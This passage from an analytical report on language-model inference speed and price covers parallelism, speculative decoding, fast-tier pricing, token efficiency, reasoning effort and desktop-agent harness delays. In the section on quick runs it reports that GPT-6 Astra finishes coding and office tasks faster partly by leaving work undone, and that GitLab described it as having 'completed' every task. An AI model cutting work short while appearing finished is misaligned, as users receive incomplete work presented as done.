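Each layer of a model multiplies a table of weights by a table with one row per user. Engineers can split this work among chips by halving the number of users each chip handles, the rows of the weight table and its columns. Doing all three takes eight times as many chips, each with an eighth of the arithmetic. But each table has only two dimensions, so each chip still has to move a quarter of the data. If moving data is the bottleneck, the work runs only four times as fast. Each chip then does half as much arithmetic per second as before, and each token costs twice as much.

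Nothing in this argument prevents a company from repeating the trick, and a second round would give 16 times the speed at four times the cost. Erdil asks why nobody sells models at such speeds, and the answer is communication delay. The chips have to combine their partial results about four times per layer, and a message between neighbouring chips takes about a microsecond however little it contains. Each exchange involves roughly √N of the N chips, and the results travel round them twice. For a model with L layers, the simplest version of Erdil's model gives

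time per token = 8L × (√N − 1) microseconds + F ÷ N

where F is the time one chip would need to fetch all the weights. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and F is 42.4 milliseconds.

| H100 chips | Fetching weights | Communication | Tokens per second | Cost per token, relative to one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 ms | 24 | 1 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 | 2.6 |
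| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 194 | 7.8 |

Speed peaks at 26 chips. With 64, the model is slower and costs three times as much to run. The simple version leaves out the time needed to send the data itself, so it shows eight chips doing better than the fourfold rule allows. The estimate is still about right, since in 2024 the fastest service on NVIDIA chips ran this model at about 150 tokens per second.

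Erdil's fuller model includes the missing factors and shows that the price rises steeply near the speed limit. For Llama 3.1 405B, a set-up that balances speed against price uses 8 chips to serve 58 requests at once, each at 61 tokens per second. The fastest possible set-up reaches 122 tokens per second, but it needs 48 chips and serves only one request at a time.

*Inference Economics of Language Models*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, gives two rules of thumb for models that use all their weights for every token. A model four times as large writes about half as fast, and doubling the speed requires memory that is eight times as fast. These rules help explain why standard speeds have risen so slowly. Erdil estimates that each new generation of NVIDIA chips up to the H100 raised speed by only about 25 per cent at a given cost per token, and larger models can easily cancel out that gain.

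### Several tokens per pass

Speculative decoding gets more than one token from each pass of the large model. A small draft model quickly generates the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass because it can process them in parallel. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one, and the draft model continues from there. The rule for accepting tokens is designed to keep the output probabilities the same as the large model's, so the speedup doesn't reduce quality.

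Suppose the large model takes 20 milliseconds per pass, the draft model takes 2 milliseconds per token, and each draft has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance. With four drafts, a round takes 28 milliseconds. The first token always counts, because the large model either accepts it or replaces it. Each later token counts only if the large model accepted all the ones before it, so the average round yields

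1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ = 2.95 tokens

That is 9.5 milliseconds per token instead of 20, or 2.1 times as fast. Eight drafts raise the gain to 2.3 times, but sixteen reduce it to 1.9, because the large model rarely accepts the last drafts and the small model still has to write them. The gain also depends on the small model's accuracy. If the large model accepts only half the drafts, using four makes generation just 1.3 times as fast.

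Erdil found that large Llama models accepted 70 to 90 per cent of the tokens drafted by small ones, and calculated that speculative decoding would double the speed of Llama 3.1 405B while raising the cost per token by about 12 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the best current methods make the writing phase about three times faster. Checking drafts takes extra arithmetic, so speculative decoding stops helping once the batch is large enough to keep the cores busy.

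Most large services probably use speculative decoding already, so today's speeds include most of the benefit. The technique matters particularly for the fastest tiers, because a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per pass allows at most 200 passes per second, however fast the memory is. A service on NVIDIA chips that writes 300 tokens per second, as GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast does at its peak, must have a shorter delay or average more than one token per pass.

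### Fewer bytes per token

Engineers can speed up generation by storing each weight in fewer bits. At 8 bits instead of 16, Llama 3 70B shrinks to 70 gigabytes, and its maximum speed on one H100 doubles to 47 tokens per second. The benefit is smaller for a model that already runs on the best number of chips, because communication between the chips takes up much of the time. In that case, Erdil's simple model implies that halving the bits increases speed by only about 26 per cent. Rounding the weights too coarsely also makes a model less accurate. Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi already uses 4 bits, which leaves little room for further reduction.

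Sparse models skip most of their weights for each token. In the usual design, called a mixture of experts, each layer has many alternative blocks of weights, or experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights per token. For a single user, the rack would fetch 16 gigabytes per token instead of 500, and the fixed delay would account for nearly all the time each token takes.

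A batch soon cancels this saving, because different users' tokens need different experts. If each token uses one expert in every s, and b users share the chips, the share of experts that the chips have to fetch is on average

1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ

When s is 32, one user needs 3 per cent of the experts, 32 users together need 64 per cent, and 100 users need 96 per cent. Sparse models still do less arithmetic in large batches, so they are cheaper to run. But they fetch much less only when batches are small, and small batches are expensive.

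### Memory on the chip itself

Cerebras avoids most of the fetching by keeping the weights next to the processing cores. It makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into dozens of chips, and puts 44 gigabytes of very fast memory on it. A large model occupies several wafers, each holding some of the layers, and tokens pass from one wafer to the next.

The drawback is limited memory. A 500-gigabyte model like Kimi would need 12 wafers for its weights alone. Epoch AI's rack of 72 NVIDIA chips, by contrast, has 13.4 terabytes of memory, as much as about 300 wafers. If the wafers also store users' histories, each could hold only about ten histories of 128,000 tokens. Long-running agents are therefore expensive to serve on this hardware.

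Cerebras hasn't made large models as fast as small ones, although it says its approach "scales smoothly with model size". In August 2025, it ran gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at 3,000 tokens per second. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably a much larger model, peaked at a quarter of that speed.

### Writing a whole block at once

Diffusion language models generate a block of tokens together instead of one after another. The model starts with blanks or random tokens and improves the whole block over several passes, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. If it fills a 64-token block in 16 passes, it averages four tokens per pass. Mercury 2, Inception's fast model, works this way.

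When a diffusion model chooses several tokens in the same pass, it can't base one choice on another. If it fills two blanks after "She flew to", it might take "New" from New York and "Angeles" from Los Angeles. Extra passes can fix such mistakes but use up the time saved. Each pass also processes the whole block, which leaves less computing capacity for other users. Diffusion could speed up an agent's long reasoning a lot, but it saves little time on a 12-token command. No company markets any of the flagship models in the previous section as a diffusion model.

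### What customers pay for speed

Fast tiers were very expensive at first. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that Anthropic charged six times the standard rate to run Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the speed. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* reports that a few months later, Anthropic charged twice the standard rate for the same speedup with Opus 4.8. Such a large, quick price cut suggests that the first price reflected scarce capacity as well as hardware costs.

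OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list, has two fast tiers. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens.

| Model and tier | Input | Output | Price, relative to standard | Advertised speed, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 30 | 150 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | 10 | 50 | 2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | 20 | 100 | 2 | up to 2 |
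| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 60 | 300 | 6 | up to 6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast, to February 2027 | 24 | 120 | 3 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast, from March 2027 | 48 | 240 | 6 | – |

OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra rise in step with the advertised speed, which is a maximum, so customers usually get less speed than they pay for. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists Claude Fable 5.2 in fast mode at $16 for input and $80 for output, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's Fast mode.

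For an agent, the surcharge on input matters more than the surcharge on output. Suppose the 20-step agent from the first section has 5,000 tokens of instructions and adds 2,000 tokens to its history at each step. With perfect caching, the task uses 45,000 tokens of new input, 475,000 of cached input and 3,000 of output. On GPT-6 Astra, at OpenAI's standard rates of $12.50, $1 and $50 per million tokens, it costs $1.19.

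| Tier (GPT-6 Astra) | Tokens per second | Task time | Cost of the task | Extra cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 150 s | $1.19 | – |
| Fast | 84 | 126 s | $2.38 | $176 |
| Ultrafast | 300 | 100 s | $7.13 | $428 |

Input makes up 87 per cent of the bill, and the fast tiers multiply its price too, even though all the time saved in this example comes from faster writing. Each hour saved costs $428, and few people's time is worth that much. Ultrafast is better value for the agent that writes 750 tokens per step, because it saves 250 seconds instead of 50. Each hour saved then costs about $129, which is still more than most office workers earn in an hour.

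Paying for speed is more attractive with GPT-6.2 Astra while its introductory price lasts. If it gains as much speed as its predecessor did, each hour the terse agent saves would cost about $109 at that price and $274 from March. For anyone who can manage with a weaker model, GPT-6.2 Sol in Ultrafast is cheaper. Until March it costs $6 for input and $30 for output, less than GPT-6.2 Astra at standard speed.

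Switching an agent to a fast tier partway through a task adds cost and delay. Anthropic keeps separate caches for the two speeds, so the model has to reprocess the entire conversation on the first fast request. This takes some time and is billed at the full uncached price, which comes to $1.60 for a history of 100,000 tokens on Fable 5.2. OpenAI charges more for very long inputs. IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists Astra Ultrafast at $120 for input and $450 for output once a request exceeds 272,000 tokens.

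Customers may value speed more than these calculations suggest. Erdil found that the speeds and prices of 2024 services made sense if a token's value rose with roughly the cube of its speed, so that doubling the speed would make a token worth eight times as much. If that were still true, almost everyone would pay double for Fast mode. It probably isn't true of computer use, because agents also spend time on other things, which limits the value of generating text faster.

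### How quickly the price of speed could fall

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared what it cost to run models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and late 2025. The lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. At that rate, a customer who won't pay the sixfold premium for Ultrafast now could buy the same ability at the same speed for today's standard price in 9 to 13 months.

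That projection has two weak points. Gundlach and colleagues always used the cheapest service available, which is rarely a fast one, so fast tiers may not get cheaper at the same rate. The total cost of running the tests also did not fall, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer, so customers who always choose the best model may keep paying just as much for speed.

Models now help make their own serving more efficient. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten many of the kernels used to run it, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips. This and related work reduced the total cost of serving by 20 per cent. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model for speculative decoding. It launched and monitored the training, and intervened when hardware failed or the training became unstable. This work made token generation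 more than 15 per cent more efficient.

A 20 per cent lower cost means 25 per cent more output for the same money. If that multiplies with the 15 per cent gain, OpenAI could produce about 44 per cent more text on the same budget. Users would notice much less, because even if the whole 15 per cent went into speed, the 20-step agent would save about 0.4 seconds per step. OpenAI doesn't give a figure for what its engineers would have achieved without Sol, so the model's own contribution is uncertain. The gains will matter much more if each new model can repeat them, and OpenAI expects the pace to increase.

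### Who will get the fast tiers

Fast tiers use more hardware per token, so they depend on how much capacity companies can spare. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use grows about tenfold. If both trends continued, demand would nearly triple relative to supply every year.

The absolute figures are much less certain. Epoch AI calculated that NVIDIA's newest chips, which provided about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce 20 billion tokens per second running a Kimi-sized model with 8,000-token prompts. With 128,000-token prompts, as in long agent sessions, the same chips could produce only 500 million. Epoch AI's estimates of demand range from 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, so there could be plenty of capacity for short questions and a serious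 shortage for agents. Token counts also don't distinguish large models from small ones, and much of the growth may come from small models, which need little hardware.

Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models and move everyday users to smaller ones. List prices haven't risen so far, and in November OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra 20 per cent cheaper per token than GPT-6 Astra. Companies have limited access instead. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. When OpenAI previewed Sol Ultrafast, it told applicants in *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* that capacity was limited and that it would choose customers partly by how well their work suited the service.

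The companies' own staff and selected businesses got the fastest models first. OpenAI's developers used Sol Ultrafast to diagnose system failures as they happened, and early customers included the trading firm Jane Street. By the end of September, business users and subscribers to OpenAI's Pro 500 plan could use Astra Ultrafast in ChatGPT Work and Codex, IT之家 reported. Anthropic offers fast mode even on its cheaper Pro plan, but subscribers pay for it separately, and in larger organisations an owner has to switch it on.

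Paying for fast mode doesn't guarantee the speed. Anthropic returns customers to standard speed when they reach their fast-mode limit. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, OpenAI may do the same in rare cases when the service is struggling and a customer's traffic rises too quickly, and it makes no contractual promise about delays for GPT-6 Astra. A slowdown matters little when an agent is tidying a spreadsheet, but users can't rely on these tiers for tasks that one late click would ruin.

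Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Cerebras agreed in January to add 750 megawatts of low-delay capacity in stages until 2028. OpenAI also offers discounts to customers who can wait, taking 30 per cent off background requests that can take up to two hours and 40 per cent off those that can take up to eight. Given a sixfold surcharge for the fastest service and a 40 per cent discount for the slowest, businesses will probably keep the fastest models for live work such as customer calls and system failures, and run most delegated office tasks at standard speed or slower.

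## Do newer models finish with fewer tokens and fewer steps?

Newer models mostly finish with fewer tokens and fewer steps. At the standard price, this has probably shortened waits more than faster text generation has. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol on short desktop tasks, and OpenAI estimates that it takes a little over half as long on long ones. But some new models write more than the ones they replaced, and some finish sooner because they do less of the job.

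### The same score with fewer tokens

The largest recorded drop in token use is in mathematics. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of an article by the Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain, compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort solved about 27 per cent of the problems using 43 million tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with 5 million, a drop of 88 per cent. Standard generation speeds rose by perhaps 10 to 20 per cent over those eight months.

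In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Denain replies to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argued that reasoning models improve mainly by thinking for longer, and that customers pay for this thinking again with every request. Denain agrees with much of that but thinks the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. One reason is distillation, in which engineers train a new model on solutions that an earlier model worked out at length, so the new model needs less text to reach them. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary work, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmark questions than on unfamiliar problems.

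The comparison also holds the score fixed, but many people choose the newest model at its highest setting. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Opus 4.6 generated about 58 million tokens on ten tests, twice as many as Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2, which used few tokens at low effort, generated 130 million at maximum effort.

Astra uses relatively few tokens even at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per test task, while Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000 and got the same score. In coding tests, Astra used a third of Sol's tokens and scored seven points higher. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 22 per cent fewer tokens than GPT-6 Astra and scored 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2, an internal test based on long professional projects.

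### From one generation to the next on the desktop

Aggarwal and colleagues ran several generations of the same model families on their 50 OSWorld tasks, which shows how far these savings carry over to computer use. Within each family, all the models in the table ran at the same effort setting. Times and counts are averages per task.

| Model (reasoning effort) | Partial score | Task time | Tokens written | Action batches |
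|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) | 79.6% | 121 s | 2,717 | 12.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 89.6% | 90 s | 1,366 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (medium) | 57.6% | 268 s | 4,125 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (medium) | 89.6% | 199 s | 3,594 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (medium) | 91.6% | 250 s | 5,365 | 27.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (xhigh) | 79.6% | 417 s | 10,701 | 69.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (xhigh) | 77.6% | 612 s | 11,505 | 56.6 |

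Astra used half as many tokens and batches as Sol, but its task time was only a quarter shorter. Each batch took about 14 seconds, up from 9.5 for Sol, although the two models generated almost the same number of tokens per batch. The harness may be the reason, since Astra ran in Codex, where the model has to request each screenshot itself, while Sol apparently ran through OpenAI's ordinary developer interface. In Epoch AI's tests, Astra also took longer to start answering.

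Effort settings are not very comparable across model generations. For example, replacing Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash at medium effort would have added 51 seconds per task, because the new model wrote about 50% more. Switching to low effort at the same time would have cut the wait from 199 seconds to 127 and slightly raised the score.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 took 47 per cent longer than version 1.1 but wrote only 8 per cent more text, so the extra text can't explain most of the slowdown. The cost per task fell from $1.69 to about $0.16. This could be because Meta now shares each chip among more users, which makes tokens cheaper but slower to generate.

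### Quick runs that leave more undone

An agent can also save steps by skipping work that the task needed. GitLab, whose platform programmers use to store and build software, tested Astra and Sol on coding tasks. A typical Astra run was 43.4 per cent faster than a typical Sol run and used 42.7 per cent fewer tokens. At the 95th percentile, among the slowest runs, Astra was 49.2 per cent faster. But Astra's changes passed the tests on only 63.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 76.7 per cent for Sol. GitLab leads its announcement with Astra having "completed" every task, which means only that each run ended with something to review.

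Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how long a failure takes to put right. Suppose a Sol run takes t minutes and a person would need h minutes to do the job by hand after a failure. Astra saves 0.434 × t minutes of waiting per run, but its extra failures cost 0.134 × h minutes on average. It comes out ahead only if

h < 3.2 × t

If Sol takes 10 minutes, Astra, the faster model, saves time overall on jobs that a person could do in under 32 minutes and loses time on longer ones. This slightly understates Astra's time savings, since some failed changes need only a small repair. GitLab suggests Astra for routine updates and small fixes, and Sol where a change has to be right the first time.

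Artificial Analysis found a similar tradeoff in office work. On its version of GDPval, Astra at maximum effort averaged 24 turns per task, against 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, but its rating was about 45 Elo points lower than Sol's. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer Astra's work about 44 times in 100. But on a different test, made of projects that would take weeks, Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol.

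The next version drew the same complaint. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the media company Every, whose staff found that GPT-6.2 Astra stopped too soon when they asked it to build complete programs. But in a test by Browser Use, which makes software for web agents, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 82 per cent, one point above GPT-6.1 Sol, and was faster and 35 per cent cheaper.

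### Why 40 minutes in one test and 15 in another?

OpenAI says Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, well over twice the 15 minutes that Aggarwal and colleagues measured at high effort.

Reasoning effort is the most likely reason for the gap. Aggarwal and colleagues measured 20.6 minutes at xhigh and didn't test Astra's maximum setting, which is higher. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort, but doesn't say which setting produced its 40 minutes. When Artificial Analysis timed Astra on other kinds of task, going from xhigh to maximum roughly doubled its time, from 9.4 minutes to 19.2. The same increase on OSWorld 2.0 would give 42 minutes, so effort alone could explain the gap.

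The tasks also differed. OpenAI used the part of the benchmark that works without internet access, while Aggarwal and colleagues chose 52 tasks from a pool of 63. Their xhigh score of 76.9 per cent is higher than OpenAI's best of 72.6, which suggests that effort wasn't the only difference and that OpenAI's tasks were harder or its harness less effective. The harness could have affected the time too. Aggarwal and colleagues let Astra batch its actions, and on the original OSWorld it was 44 per cent slower without batching. A similar slowdown here would increase their time from 15 minutes to about 22.

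Finally, OpenAI's times come from "latency simulations". The company doesn't describe the method, but a simulation like this would normally combine the number of calls and tokens in a recorded run with assumed speeds. In Aggarwal and colleagues' xhigh runs, Astra wrote 18,332 tokens in 53 batches. At 50 tokens per second, writing them takes about 6 minutes, and the desktop adds roughly 2 more at 2.5 seconds per batch. To reach 40 minutes, OpenAI would have had to assume another 36 seconds of delay per batch, compared with about 14 in the measured runs. OpenAI's runs more likely really were longer.

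For someone using Astra in Codex at high effort, 15 minutes is the better estimate. OpenAI's figures are still useful for comparing generations, because it presumably simulated both models in the same way. In those figures, Astra takes 47 per cent less time than Sol, which came out less than two months earlier.

### When more thinking saves time

More reasoning makes each step longer, so it can only save time by removing steps. Suppose an agent needs N steps of c seconds each, and extra reasoning adds d seconds to every step but brings the number down to M. The task gets shorter if

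M × (c + d) < N × c

Extra reasoning is more likely to save time on a model that generates tokens quickly. The 20-step agent from the first section spends 7.5 seconds per step. If it writes 600 more tokens of reasoning per step at 50 tokens per second, each step takes 12 seconds longer, so it has to finish in 7 steps to save time. At 300 tokens per second, a step takes 5 seconds without the extra reasoning and 7 with it, so finishing in 14 steps is enough.

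Aggarwal and colleagues varied the effort and kept the model and harness fixed. The table includes one result from CUA-World, a test of long jobs in specialist software.

| Model and test | Change in effort | Task time | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, OSWorld | low to medium | 492 → 268 s | 33.6 → 57.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OSWorld | low to medium | 127 → 250 s | 91.6 → 91.6% |
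| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OSWorld 2.0 | low to medium | 1,387 → 2,052 s | 35.3 → 59.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OSWorld 2.0 | medium to high | 2,052 → 3,059 s | 59.9 → 60.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld 2.0 | low to medium | 904 → 828 s | 68.2 → 67.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld 2.0 | medium to high | 828 → 914 s | 67.2 → 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, CUA-World | high to xhigh | 1,108 → 1,515 s | 94.2 → 93.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash Preview took nearly four minutes less per task at medium reasoning effort than at low effort, mainly because it made 33 model calls instead of 56. It wrote more per call at medium effort (about 127 tokens instead of 29), but the average call still took slightly less time (8.2 seconds instead of 8.8). At low effort, the model often repeated actions that had already failed, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations instead of typing it. Low effort also cost more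 than twice as much ($1.40 per task instead of $0.59), because input is billed on every call.

Gemini 3.8 Flash already solved nearly all the OSWorld tasks at low effort, so more reasoning had few useless steps to remove. At medium effort it took more steps, 27 batches instead of 17, and doubled the time and cost for the same score. At high effort it took 348 seconds and scored four points lower.

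On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the same model took 48 per cent longer at medium effort than at low, but earned 70 per cent more credit. Much of the extra time seems to have gone on tasks that it couldn't finish at low effort. On the five tasks where it got full marks at all three settings, it took only 6 per cent longer at medium effort than at low, but more than twice as long at high effort for the same score. Five tasks are too few to establish exact percentages, but the difference of nearly half an hour per task at high effort is unlikely to be due to chance.

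Low effort made failures slow for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but it doesn't always have that effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash took less time at low effort on OSWorld 2.0, partly because it did less of the work.

Astra's time changed little between low and high effort. On the 13 OSWorld 2.0 tasks it finished at every setting, it averaged 792 seconds at low, 753 at medium and 817 at high, then 1,132 at xhigh. The small difference between low and medium may be chance. The increase at xhigh is more likely to be real, because Astra also issued more actions to complete the same tasks, averaging 223 per task compared with 171 at high.

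Extra thinking saves time when an agent is stuck or repeating itself, but wastes it when the agent already gets the job right. On hard tasks, it improves the result but takes longer. Aggarwal and colleagues advise developers to start at low or medium effort and raise it only if tests on their own tasks show a gain.

### Several actions per reply

Batching actions shortens a task without reducing the model's reasoning, provided the model can predict what the screen will look like. When Aggarwal and colleagues made Astra (xhigh) look at a new screenshot after every action, its score stayed at 91.6 per cent, but its average time rose from 127 seconds to 183.

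The restricted agent used fewer actions per task, 16.5 instead of 19.9, but it needed 16.5 rounds with the desktop instead of 7.1 and wrote 24 per cent more text. Each extra round added about 6 seconds.

Results for the open-weight Kimi K3 were mixed. One version of its harness allowed several tool calls per reply, and the other allowed one call, which could contain a short program with several clicks. At maximum effort, allowing several calls cut the time from 606 seconds to 444 and raised the score by four points. At high effort, it increased the time from 305 seconds to 358 and lowered the score by two points. Both versions used about nine batches at high effort, so batching could save little.

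A model can also take few steps and still be slow. At maximum effort with multiple calls, Kimi took fewer than 12 batches per task, not many more than Astra (xhigh), but each batch took 38 seconds.

### The same model in another harness

Changing only the harness can reduce the number of steps yet lengthen the wait. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, both in Codex and through a simpler agent that called the model directly.

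| Effort | Harness | Partial score | Task time | Action batches | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Direct | 61.8% | 74 s | 10.1 | 1,063 |
| Low | Codex | 75.6% | 145 s | 7.2 | 3,191 |
| Medium | Direct | 75.6% | 119 s | 14.4 | 1,751 |
| Medium | Codex | 67.6% | 189 s | 9.5 | 4,524 |
| High | Direct | 81.6% | 161 s | 18.3 | 3,358 |
| High | Codex | 79.6% | 325 s | 15.6 | 8,637 |

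Codex needed fewer batches than the direct agent at every setting but took 1.6 to 2 times as long, and Luna wrote about three times as much text in Codex. Part of the extra text is presumably the commands Luna has to write there to reach the desktop. At low effort, Codex scored much higher, at 75.6 per cent, but the direct agent reached the same score sooner at medium effort.

OpenAI has since released Astra alongside a version of Codex with faster computer use. It says the two together finished tasks on Mind2Web, a test of everyday jobs on websites, 1.9 times as fast as the existing Sol set-up. Because the model and the harness changed together, it's unclear from this figure how much each contributed.

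A harness can matter more than a new generation of model. Mowshowitz quotes results from the ARC Prize Foundation for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent must learn by playing. The model scored 100 per cent for $4,100 with a harness adapted to OpenAI's service, but 70.3 per cent for $24,200 with the foundation's standard harness. These figures don't measure time, but the run that cost about six times as much probably used many more tokens.

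### Faster answers or longer thinking?

A laboratory that can get the same result with half the tokens can give its customers a shorter wait, or let the model think as long as before and get a better result. OpenAI has a commercial reason to favour fewer tokens. Its president, Greg Brockman, says in Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* that buyers really want "the price per task". Using fewer tokens lowers that price and usually shortens the task.

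Prices can fall without any gain in speed, though, as Muse Spark's did. Roodman (2026) calculates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47 per cent per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. No measurement of computer use shows waits falling nearly that fast. Some of the saving comes from cheaper hardware and smaller profit margins, which don't make an agent finish sooner.

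Laboratories also have a strong incentive to let models think longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest number of tokens a model can use productively grows over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. If extra thinking keeps improving the results of new models, laboratories that compete on benchmark scores will keep offering settings that use it. OpenAI publishes the best score achieved at any effort level, which rewards offering such settings.

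Total token use is poor evidence of whether newer models finish tasks with fewer tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) attributes the growth to falling prices, but more users and bigger jobs would raise the total even if newer models used fewer tokens on the same task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* likewise distinguishes a model that uses more compute on a given task from one that takes on larger tasks.

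Labs will probably sell both quick answers and long deliberation, since effort settings let one model do either. The top setting may keep taking as long as customers will tolerate. Waits should shrink at the lower settings, which are already good enough to use on short desktop tasks. Astra at low effort scores nine points higher than Sol at xhigh and finishes 19 seconds sooner.

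## Which delays remain once the model is fast?

If GPT-6 Astra could write its replies instantly, an average OSWorld task would still take it nearly a minute. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, Astra takes 89.5 seconds per task at low reasoning effort. At 50 tokens per second, writing takes about 32 of those seconds. Software takes another 14 seconds to carry out the clicks and capture the screen. The remaining 44 or so are spent starting each reply and on the harness's own work, which the researchers didn't time separately.

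Most of the 14 seconds is a precautionary delay that engineers could remove. Slow websites and people who have to approve an action are harder to speed up.

### Two seconds after every click

Most agents can't watch the screen and move on as soon as a menu appears, as a person would, so the harness waits a fixed time after each action and then takes a screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues timed each part of a click in two common test systems, OSWorld's own and Gym-Anything, and in FastCUA, which they built to remove as much of the delay as possible.

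| Part of one click (milliseconds) | Gym-Anything | OSWorld | FastCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait | 2,100 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Carrying out the click | 154 | 199 | 27 |
| Capturing and delivering the screenshot | 497 | 325 | 2 |
| Communication and other work | 53 | under 1 | 10 |
| Total | 2,804 | 2,524 | 39 |

The fixed wait makes up at least three quarters of the delay in both common systems. FastCUA removes this wait, keeps an up-to-date picture of the screen in memory, and sends the action and the screenshot in a single exchange. Its total includes communication between two virtual machines, which the other columns leave out. Without that communication, a click takes 28 milliseconds and pressing Escape takes 2. Most of that click time is a deliberate gap between pressing and releasing the mouse button.

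The length of the wait after each action is largely a matter of habit. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that the official OSWorld scripts for different agents pause for 0 to 10 seconds. Two agents can therefore get different times on the same benchmark because their scripts set different pauses.

With the usual delays, Astra's environment time averages 12.7 seconds per task, or 14 per cent of the total, excluding pauses that Astra requests. That is about 2.2 seconds per batch of about three actions, so the actions in a batch seem to share one wait.

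The share was about 1 per cent for GTA1, one of the 2025 agents that Abhyankar and colleagues timed. The two figures aren't comparable. One per cent of a 20- to 30-second step is about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the 2025 set-up must have used a much shorter wait or not counted it. In Su and colleagues' tests, one agent spent 30 per cent of its task time outside model calls, although that includes some of the harness's work.

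### Removing the wait made the agent slower

Aggarwal and colleagues ran Astra at low effort on their 50 OSWorld tasks, five times with the usual delays and five times with FastCUA. The figures are averages per task.

| | Usual delays | FastCUA |
|---|---|---|
| Partial score | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Agent time (model calls and harness) | 75.7 s | 93.9 s |
| Pauses the agent requested | 1.1 s | 4.7 s |
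| Other environment time | 12.7 s | 0.3 s |
| Task time | 89.5 s | 99.0 s |
| Action batches | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Tokens written | 1,579 | 1,328 |
| Model cost | $0.53 | $0.91 |

With FastCUA, the desktop responded almost at once, but the average task took 9.5 seconds longer than with the usual delays. This is unlikely to be chance, because even the slowest run with the usual delays (an average of 92.1 seconds per task) was faster than the fastest run with FastCUA (94.0 seconds).

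Astra lost the time because screenshots arrived before the software had responded. In one task, it opened the Save As window, but the screenshot it received didn't show the window yet. It requested another, which came 5.8 seconds later and showed the window. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, a pause of about a tenth of a second would have been enough.

Astra requested longer pauses with FastCUA, which used up nearly a third of the saving. The extra rounds with the desktop used up more, adding 18 seconds of agent time per task. Astra wrote less text than before, so the added time didn't come from writing.

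Even if Astra had worked exactly as it did with the usual delays, FastCUA would have saved only 12 seconds, cutting the task to about 77 seconds. Those 12 seconds will matter more as models speed up. If agent time fell to 20 seconds, they would make up more than a third of the task.

### Could training cure this?

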